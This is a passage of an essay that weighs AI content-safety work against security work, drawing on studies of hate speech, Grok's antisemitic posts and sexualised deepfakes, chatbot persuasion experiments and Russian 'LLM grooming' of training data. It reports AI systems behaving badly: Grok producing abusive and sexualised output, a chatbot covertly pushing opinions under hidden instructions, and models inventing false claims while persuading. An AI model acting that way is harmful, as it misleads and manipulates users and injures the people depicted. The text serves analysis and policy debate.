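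The last reason concerns universities. Chalkidis and Søgaard think academic researchers tend to follow the AI companies, which have more money and computing power and hire away many of the best people. If so, a change of priorities at a few companies could eventually shift much of the published research as well.

Some of the skills used in hate speech work would not transfer to other safety work. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier, staff spent several weeks rewriting its rules, consulting experts and retraining it. An engineer who builds hate speech classifiers could probably do much of that work on a new subject, but a specialist in extremist slang could not replace the biologists. If the same team moved to work on payments, more of the engineers' skills would transfer than the subject specialists', though Willison's doubts about filters apply to the engineers' work too.

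The documents Chalkidis and Søgaard collected suggest that developers have so far added topics more than they have replaced them. Cybersecurity and weapons gained attention while hate speech remained a main concern, and the number of safety papers more than tripled in three years. With growth that fast, many organisations can hire new people for security work instead of reassigning existing staff.

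### When one concern displaces another

Whether money saved on one problem would go to another depends on who controls it. Scott Alexander discussed this question in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021), a reply to the economist Daron Acemoglu. Some readers had defended Acemoglu by arguing that public interest in AI is limited, so worry about superintelligence leaves less of it for problems such as unemployment.

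Alexander points out that people hardly ever argue this way about anything else. Nobody asks the public to worry less about police brutality so that it can worry more about police who fake evidence, because concern about one kind of abuse tends to increase concern about the other. Economists would call the two worries complements. Nor does anyone ask people to forget obstruction in Congress so that they can focus on new COVID variants, because the topics are too unrelated to compete meaningfully. Acemoglu's defenders can be right only if worries about present and future AI are substitutes, so that more of one means less of the other. Alexander struggles to find another example of this that isn't just an attempt to score points against political opponents.

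Alexander finds it more plausible that one cause takes from another when they compete for money. He recalls an article that urged spending on support for disabled people instead of research into cures, which makes sense if one agency or charity has a fixed sum for disability. Similarly, people complain that airport screeners check shoes when they should check passenger lists, and the same agency could do either. But the money for research on long-term AI risk came from donors such as Elon Musk and the Long-Term Future Fund. Alexander expects that if they stopped funding it, they would turn to pandemics, nuclear war or some unrelated interest rather than the present-day harms of AI.

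A developer's safety budget looks more like the disability fund if the same managers can assign an engineer to either hate speech or agent security. Alexander's reasoning is therefore a weak defense of content work inside a company, but a much stronger one elsewhere. A foundation that pays for research on online hatred because it cares about the victims would be unlikely to pay for secure shopping agents instead. Much of the academic work in the conference counts may be hard to redirect for the same reason.

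There is experimental evidence about public attention, but it concerns the opposite accusation, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

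The items about extinction made people more worried about extinction. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In the third experiment, ratings for immediate harms rose by 0.12 points, but the increase was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

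In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment did not replicate this result. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction, a more careful claim than the one in their title. Participants answered in the same survey in which they read the headlines, so the experiments cannot show what months of news coverage would do.

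Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, welcomed the study and wrote that he had already stopped believing the distraction argument. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. Narayanan sees little sign of distraction among individuals or among the groups that lobby governments. He argues that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners on AI ethics and on AI safety have often benefited from each other's work, even though they generally refuse to cooperate. Mowshowitz, however, thinks ethics campaigns have made "safety" such an unpopular word in Washington that people worried about extinction struggle to get a hearing. This resembles the backlash that Albergotti and Christiano feared.

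The experiments provide only limited evidence for or against the critics of content safety. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post points out that they do not show whether concern about present harms reduces concern about extinction. They also did not cover the security of agents, and they measured public opinion, whereas the critics object to how companies assign engineers. People can become more concerned about both kinds of risk at once, but the hours an engineer spends on one are not available for the other, and Mowshowitz accepts that anyone with limited resources has to choose.

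## The harm done by hate speech and abusive content

Whether a developer should move an engineer off content work depends partly on how much harm hateful and abusive material causes, and how much of it the developer could prevent. Defenders of content safety are usually concerned about more than hurt feelings. Some posts incite violence by portraying a group as dangerous and calling for someone to act. Others cause harm more slowly, by changing what people think their neighbours will tolerate. A man who dislikes immigrants may keep quiet while he thinks others would disapprove, but seeing many popular abusive posts can persuade him that they wouldn't.

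Harassment harms the person it targets. A councillor who receives hundreds of threats may resign, and people who saw it happen may decide never to stand for office. A fake nude photograph does harm more directly, injuring the person it depicts as soon as other people see it.

When harm depends on how readers act, it is hard to prove that the content caused it. In May, Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, reported that illegal hate and terrorist content persisted on some of the largest social networks. It called this a particular concern after several attacks on British Jews, including one at a Manchester synagogue. But the same tensions can produce both angry posts and attacks, so their occurring together does not show that one led to the other.

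### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, tried to separate cause from coincidence. They studied Germany from January 2015 to February 2017, when about a million refugees arrived. Their data included 3,335 incidents aimed at refugees, mostly property damage but also 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. For each week, they counted posts containing the word "refugee" on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other German party. For each of 4,466 municipalities, they calculated the share of residents who had been active on that page.

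Without its control variables, their basic equation is

attacks per refugee = β × (AfD page users per resident × refugee posts that week) + town effect + week effect.

The town effect accounts for anything that makes one town permanently more violent than another, and the week effect accounts for national events that raise attacks everywhere. β then measures whether attacks rise more in towns with many AfD page users than in towns with few when the page carries many posts about refugees.

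When the AfD page is busier, attacks increase more in cities where the page is used more. For two cities whose use of the page differs as much as Bochum's and Hannover's, the difference in attacks is about 0.013 per 10,000 asylum seekers larger in a busy week than in a quiet week with about 123 fewer posts. That increase is roughly 35% of the average weekly rate of 0.038.

This could still be a coincidence if towns with many AfD page users are more hostile to refugees and react more strongly to bad news. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked for times when people lost access to Facebook for reasons unrelated to refugees. They found 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week. There were about 70% fewer attacks in those weeks, and the link between AfD posts and attacks disappeared. If attacks had been causing the posts rather than the reverse, the outages should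 have reduced the posts but not the attacks.

The 70% figure is fragile, however, because attacks were rare. An average municipality had only 0.007 attacks a week, so at that rate there would have been about two attacks in all 313 cases. The estimated effect of the outages also seems too large. If outages worked only by removing Facebook's influence, they should have lowered β from 0.369 to zero. Instead they lowered it by about 2.04. Müller and Schwarz attribute the size of the effect to outages cutting people off from social media completely, but that should only reduce the link to zero.

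Their results from eight nationwide outages of Facebook itself are more believable. β was 0.398 in ordinary weeks and 0.327 lower in weeks with an outage, which left it close to zero. There were about 40% fewer attacks in those weeks. The rest of the internet kept working, so the effect is less likely to have come from another website. But there were only eight outages, and the whole week is recorded as affected even if Facebook was down for only part of it.

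Müller and Schwarz tested whether chance could explain the results by replacing the real outages with randomly chosen ones 500 times. The real internet outages gave a stronger statistical result than 97% of the random sets, and the real Facebook outages gave a stronger one than 95%. Posts on the AfD page about Muslims, Jews or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The link between posts about refugees and attacks on them was weaker in weeks when Brexit, Donald Trump's election or the European football championship held the public's attention.

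### What the critics dispute

An earlier draft drew heavy criticism in 2018, after the New York Times reported that attacks rose by about 50% wherever Facebook use was well above average. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018) pointed out that the latest draft had reduced this to 35%. Much of the mockery was aimed at Müller and Schwarz's measure of general Facebook use, which counted people active on Nutella's German Facebook page. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that the measure was meant only to give a sense of ordinary Facebook use. The main results do not depend on it, since they use the AfD's page.

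The economist Tyler Cowen raised more serious doubts in Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018). He argued that Facebook activity and attacks may both rise in tense times, as they did after men harassed women in Cologne on New Year's Eve. Controlling for the week removes the part of such a shock that is the same everywhere, but not the part that hits AfD strongholds harder, so the causal argument depends on the outages. Cowen quoted the analyst Ben Thompson's complaint that nobody had tested the outage results for robustness. The random outages in the 2019 version partly address this.

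Cowen also suggested that, if the outages did reduce violence, attackers may have been using Facebook to organise, as they might once have used the telephone. If so, removing hateful posts would do little to stop them organising, because they could arrange a meeting in polite language. There is some evidence against this explanation in the data, since incidents at demonstrations, which need the most organising, showed no significant link to the posts, whereas arson, assault and property damage did.

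The researchers told the New York Times that the effect accounted for a tenth of all anti-refugee violence, which Cowen thought was the most useful number. That would be about 330 incidents in two years. Müller and Schwarz claim only that Facebook can push some people who already feel hatred into acting on it, not that it creates hatred from nothing.

Showing that removing posts prevents violence requires further evidence. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) examined a 2017 German law that threatened platforms with large fines for leaving up obviously illegal posts. They found that it reduced anti-refugee crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. This is closer to C′ in the formula, the harm prevented by more content work. But two of the three researchers also did the earlier work, so this isn't independent confirmation,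 and the law applied to platforms, not to developers of AI models.

### Myanmar

The gravest case is Myanmar, where the army's "clearance operations" of 2017 drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that senior generals should face prosecution for genocide. According to Time, the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had told reporters that social media played a "determining role" in the conflict, and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook. Facebook admitted it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018).

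Investigators later traced much of the material to Myanmar's army. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions, examined activity on 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017. The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reported its finding that the army had secretly run the network of pages in a "systematic and coordinated" way. The pages carried more than 10,000 hateful posts, according to Rohingya Vision's *IIMM announces Myanmar military’s spread of anti-Rohingya hate speech*. Under one post, over 200 comments called for killing or expelling Rohingya.

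These findings show that the army spread hatred of the Rohingya while its soldiers were attacking them, and that Facebook let its posts reach a potential audience of millions. But they do not establish how many people would have lived if Facebook had removed the posts. In a passage quoted by Silicon Republic, the mission asked for a thorough and independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence. The same army wrote the posts and commanded the soldiers, who could have received their orders without Facebook. The posts may have mattered more by encouraging civilians to join in, or by making the public readier to accept the killing.

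Myanmar also shows why hate speech and propaganda are hard to treat as separate problems, since the army's pages spread hate speech as part of an influence operation. The army needed Facebook to reach an audience, but it didn't need a language model because it had enough people to write 10,000 posts by hand.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Two failures of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, show more directly what AI can add. Grok has an account on the social network X, where users can address it and get replies in public. On 8 July 2025, the account praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were prone to hating white people.

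xAI apologised four days later and blamed a change to the software around the model, which it said had been active for 16 hours. The change had added instructions telling Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. When those posts were extremist, Grok's replies were too. xAI removed the instructions. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts, which had insulted the country's president, and Poland's digital minister said he would report the chatbot to the European Commission.

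The episode was embarrassing and probably frightened some people who read the posts, but there is no evidence that it led to violence. X already carried plenty of antisemitism, but Grok's posts may have had more influence than an anonymous user's because they came from the platform's own chatbot, which many people treated as a source of facts. The repair also took little effort. By xAI's account, the problem came from a few lines of instructions, so a competent test before release might have prevented it without months of refusal training.

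### Grok's sexualised images

The second failure did far more direct harm. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it to remove the person's clothes or put them in a sexual pose. Software for making fake nudes had existed for years, but users had to find it and then find an audience for the pictures. Grok made the picture in response to a short message and posted it publicly on a large social network, sometimes where the victim's own followers could see it.

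The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million Grok had posted over 11 days. With the help of an AI classifier, it judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualised, which implies about three million in all. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives a separate figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

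Not all of the three million images were fake nudes of real people, because CCDH also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs from images of people Grok had invented.

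CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. Given the sample's size, that estimate must be based on roughly 100 pictures, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the figure as a minimum and describes all the images as child sexual abuse material. CCDH's definition is too broad to support that, because it may cover pictures that were not illegal. Even if only a tenth were illegal, Grok would have produced about 2,300 illegal images of children in 11 days.

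On 9 January, xAI limited image editing to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised pictures when users said outright that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-made images still on the Grok platform.

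### What regulators and courts have done

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, lists the case as open, with no finding yet on whether X broke the law. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. If X loses, it could pay up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. However, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside Britain's Online Safety Act because they do not let users share material with each other, search the web or produce pornography.

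The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December. Vergnolle found that X had never assessed Grok in its three annual reports on systemic risk, and had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" in one of them. People suing xAI allege that it trained its model on such material and left out industry-standard safeguards, but this has not been proven.

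On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Developers must also build in adequate technical safeguards before they sell a system in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A developer with European customers can therefore no longer treat preventing these images as optional and move the staff who do it to other work.

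Grok is only one source of such material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It placed about two-thirds of them in the most severe category under British law. The charity counts what its analysts find, so part of the increase may reflect where they looked, but a rise of more than 250-fold is too large for that to be the most likely explanation. Some of this material reuses the faces of real children or images of their past abuse. When the child is invented, investigators may still spend time looking for a real victim.

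### Which outputs do the most harm

Critics who object to spending a month on racist jokes are often right. An insult read only by the user who requested it adds almost nothing to what is already online. The exceptions include cases where a chatbot abuses a child, or a person in distress who had asked for help, because neither requested the abuse.

The objection is weaker when the output is public, as when Grok's antisemitic replies reached people who had not asked for them. Still, evidence from Germany suggests that more text would not automatically mean more violence. The link between AfD posts and attacks was stronger where users of the AfD page received more comments and likes, so a post that nobody notices probably does little. Anyone can write a hateful post, but getting people to read it is hard. A model's refusal to write a post does not make it harder to find readers, but a platform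 does when it removes the post or closes a network of fake accounts. A developer can still help by detecting customers who produce such posts in bulk.

Targeted harassment is more dangerous because the abuser already knows who will receive the messages. The labour of writing them used to limit the harm, but one person with a language model could send a journalist hundreds of threats, each worded differently, so that they seem to come from many people and get past filters that look for duplicates.

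The difficult step in abusing someone with fake sexual images used to be making a convincing picture, which took skill or special software. Grok let users do it with a one-sentence prompt. A safeguard in the model can therefore prevent harm that would not have happened without the model, although some users will turn to other tools. This is the strongest evidence for content safety, but critics can reasonably answer that it is not evidence for work on hate speech. Andreessen is hostile to speech rules but accepts bans on child pornography, and Britain's AI Security Institute kept child abuse within its remit when it dropped bias and free speech.

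The value of another specialist also depends on the company. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents first reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. By the end of that year, Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. One more person on such a small team could prevent a great deal of harm, and moving one of them to payment security would have been reckless. A developer that already blocks sexual images of real people and tests its chatbot's instructions before release would lose much less by moving someone who works on making the model refuse a few more racist jokes.

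## The harm done by AI propaganda

Like posts that incite violence, propaganda does harm through what its readers then believe or do, so the harm is hard to measure. AI could make propaganda more harmful in three ways. A chatbot could persuade people one at a time. Someone with thousands of fake accounts could use AI to write for all of them and make a fringe opinion look popular. A government could also publish many false stories online, which companies' chatbots then find and repeat.

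There is good evidence that chatbots can change the minds of people who discuss politics with them. The evidence that AI propaganda has reached enough people to change an election's result is much weaker.

### Persuasion in conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, is the largest study of how well chatbots persuade. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

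Several of the researchers, including Hackenburg, worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and the British government helped pay for the study. The institute dropped bias and free speech from its remit, but its work on persuasion suggests that it regards mass manipulation as a security problem. Critics of content safety usually treat propaganda as a content issue.

The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the version released the previous August. The two are probably about the same size, so the difference likely comes from how OpenAI trained the later one. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training had a smaller effect, adding about 1.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added only about 0.4 points.

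Facts worked better than storytelling or moral appeals. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, while models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3. But the claims they presented as facts were often wrong. The newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasiveness would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

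The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pressed for more and more evidence eventually runs out of true claims and starts inventing false ones. If so, a filter that removed every falsehood would not necessarily make propaganda less effective.

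Refusal training has a more basic limit, which is that a determined propagandist does not need the large companies' products. The researchers took a small model that anyone can download and added a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

In a companion study in Nature by Hause Lin and colleagues, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points, although Science in Poland gives the figure as 2.3.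 Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points. The largest shift came in an experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote. Rand, who also worked on this study, gave those figures in The Star's *Studies* (2025) and cautioned that they measure voting intentions, not actual votes. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them.

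*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making false claims.

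In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed attitudes most were not those that produced the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who did. A propagandist may therefore achieve more by stirring up sympathisers than by converting opponents, much as Müller and Schwarz argued that Facebook pushed some people who already hated refugees into attacking them. But signing a petition takes far less commitment than violence, so the experiments do not show that a chatbot could incite an attack.

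### From a survey to an election

A ten-point shift in a survey does not mean a ten-point shift in an election. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message. In a campaign, the other side is also persuading voters, and some voters who change their minds switch back before they vote.

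A simple model shows how much these things matter. Let N be the number of voters, e the share who have a persuasive conversation, p the share of those who switch their vote, and r the share of switches that last until election day. If side 1 and side 2 both use chatbots, side 1's net gain is

N × (e₁p₁r₁ − e₂p₂r₂).

Suppose there are a million voters and side 1 gets 2% of them to talk to its chatbot. If 10% of those people switch and 35% of the switches last, side 1 gains 700 votes. If side 2 has an equally good chatbot but reaches only 1% of voters, it wins back 350. Side 1's net gain is 350 votes, or 0.035% of the electorate. These numbers are invented, but the 10% and 35% are close to what the experiments found. A gain of that size would decide only a very close election.

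The value of r depends on timing. In the Science study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the figure for Lin's American participants at about a third. In the study of expert persuaders, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would do best to hold its conversations in the last few days before the vote, when its opponents will also be most active.

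Exposure is probably the greatest obstacle. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for whatever they liked. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

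Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that the open conversation would have shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

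The hidden campaign failed partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Those who did see it usually got a few sentences in a conversation about something else. They also seem to have noticed, since they rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Suspicion may weaken the message too. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is politically biased.

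A company could have a larger effect than the experiment found, because the hidden instruction was deliberately gentle and nobody had trained the model specifically to persuade. However, people tend to have weak opinions about basic income, so Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a subject that divides the parties. They also cite Anthropic's figures on Americans' use of Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of conversations concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

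Persuasion by chatbot may still be good value for a campaign. Chen and colleagues estimated that it would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary methods, but would be much harder to expand. The models they tested were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. A year later, seven newer models were more persuasive than advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). So chatbots are getting better at the second step, while the first remains difficult. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in 2025. Chen and colleagues criticise the company for judging an earlier model largely by people's ratings of how persuasive its messages were, which seldom match the messages' real effect.

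These results partly support the critics of content safety. Spending another month training a model to refuse to write political arguments will prevent little harm if hardly anyone would have read them. Checking that nobody has secretly changed a popular chatbot's instructions would probably be more useful. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Outsiders can catch this kind of interference by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions, because hidden persuasion has to appear in its answers. Keeping intruders and rogue employees away from a chatbot's instructions is AI security, even when the purpose is to prevent propaganda.

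### Fake voices in public debate

A propagandist can join a conversation that voters are already having instead of waiting for them to start one. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of "swarms" of AI agents that work together while posing as separate people. Their colleagues include Rand and Christopher Summerfield, who also worked on the persuasion experiments, and the journalist Maria Ressa.

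Older bot networks tended to repeat the same message, which made them fairly easy to find. AI agents could each write in their own style, reply to critics and change tactics when a message failed. They could also influence people without winning any arguments, because if dozens of apparently unconnected people in a local forum say the same thing, other members may conclude that it is the normal opinion and keep their doubts to themselves. Large governments can already hire people to do this, so AI mainly saves them money, but it could let small groups run operations they could never have staffed.

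Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence that AI lets propagandists publish more without losing credibility, and that people rate some falsehoods written cheaply by AI as more human than those written by people. Their paper is a forecast and does not show that a swarm has changed a country's politics. They write that the eventual effect is "not predetermined". Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, extend the warning to democracy and development in Africa.

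Reports on the 2024 elections describe much more modest effects. In May, OpenAI said it had shut down five covert influence operations that used its models, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. Meta reported that AI-made content accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its services around the year's major elections. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined.

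Those numbers are reassuring about 2024, but a company can report only the operations it has caught, and the most successful swarm would be one that nobody recognised. The companies also have a commercial reason to play the problem down. The figures are of little use for judging newer agents, which can run accounts for long periods without supervision. According to the study of expert persuaders, political campaigns and covert operations were reportedly using AI by 2026 to hold two-way text conversations with the public. This shows that propagandists find the method worth trying, but it does not show that the method works.

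Even when AI does the writing, a propagandist still has to get each account past the platform's checks and get people to read its posts. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how convincing a message is and too little on how many people see it. A swarm of accounts might reach more people by liking and sharing each other's posts, since the platform's ranking software may then rate those posts as popular and show them to real users. Fake crowds may therefore be a greater danger than persuasive chatbots, although the evidence for their effect is currently weaker.

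The best defence against a swarm is to look for linked accounts instead of judging posts one at a time. Platforms are best placed to do this, since they can see who shares whose posts.

### Planting stories for chatbots to repeat

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network as about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites seem to have few readers; The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit organisation, concluded that the network was probably trying to influence AI models rather than human readers. It called the technique "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

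A planted story can reach a chatbot's users in two ways. A developer may train a model on it, along with billions of other pages, or a chatbot may find it while searching the web to answer a question. In the second case, the story can affect answers soon after it is published, without any new training.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). That figure became the main evidence that grooming works.

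Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this conclusion. From Manchester and Bern, they tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to an article published by UTS (2025), an Australian university. The article's writer also tested two of NewsGuard's stories, including a false report that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. ChatGPT and Copilot both called the stories false.

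Alyukov and colleagues think most of the failures come from "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If someone asks a chatbot about an invented incident in a small Ukrainian town, the only pages it can find may be those written by the people who invented the incident. This can happen whether or not those people were thinking about chatbots.

The two audits contradict each other less than their percentages suggest. NewsGuard chose stories that the Pravda network had definitely spread, which made failures more likely, and the chatbots may have improved before the later test. Both audits were small. Neither percentage estimates how often people encounter Russian propaganda when they ask a chatbot ordinary questions, and the actual rate is probably much lower than either implies.

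DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a newer audit, strengthens one part of the grooming theory. It found pages from the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers often use for training, along with signs that models had absorbed some of the material. DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, considers the network almost certainly intended to influence language models. But neither that intention nor the pages' presence in the archive shows that the effort succeeded. The pages may make up a tiny part of a model's training data, and developers filter such archives before using them.

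Whether grooming or a data void causes a chatbot's false answers matters less for what developers should do. Refusal training doesn't help when a user asks an innocent question and gets a false answer. In either case, the chatbot needs to judge its sources better and say when it has found only poor ones. That would also help a shopping agent deal with fake reviews, although a model that is good at spotting false stories will not necessarily resist hidden instructions.

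### Damage to a society's ability to correct its mistakes

So far the evidence suggests that most AI propaganda has small effects on individuals. Defenders of content safety can reply that many small effects may seriously damage a society. The most developed version of this idea is in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which argues that an AI catastrophe could be accumulative. Smaller harms, which people usually treat as ethical or social problems, could build up until they cross a critical threshold. Kasirzadeh distinguishes this from the decisive catastrophe people usually picture, in which a single event, probably involving a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

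Propaganda fits this account because societies depend on their ability to notice and correct mistakes. Suppose a government starts a disastrous war. Reporters have to find out what is happening, citizens have to believe them, and enough people have to know that others share their anger before they will vote or protest. Propaganda can interfere at each stage without convincing anyone that the war is going well. It may only need to make people distrust all reports, or make opponents of the war think they are alone. Each later mistake then becomes harder to correct.

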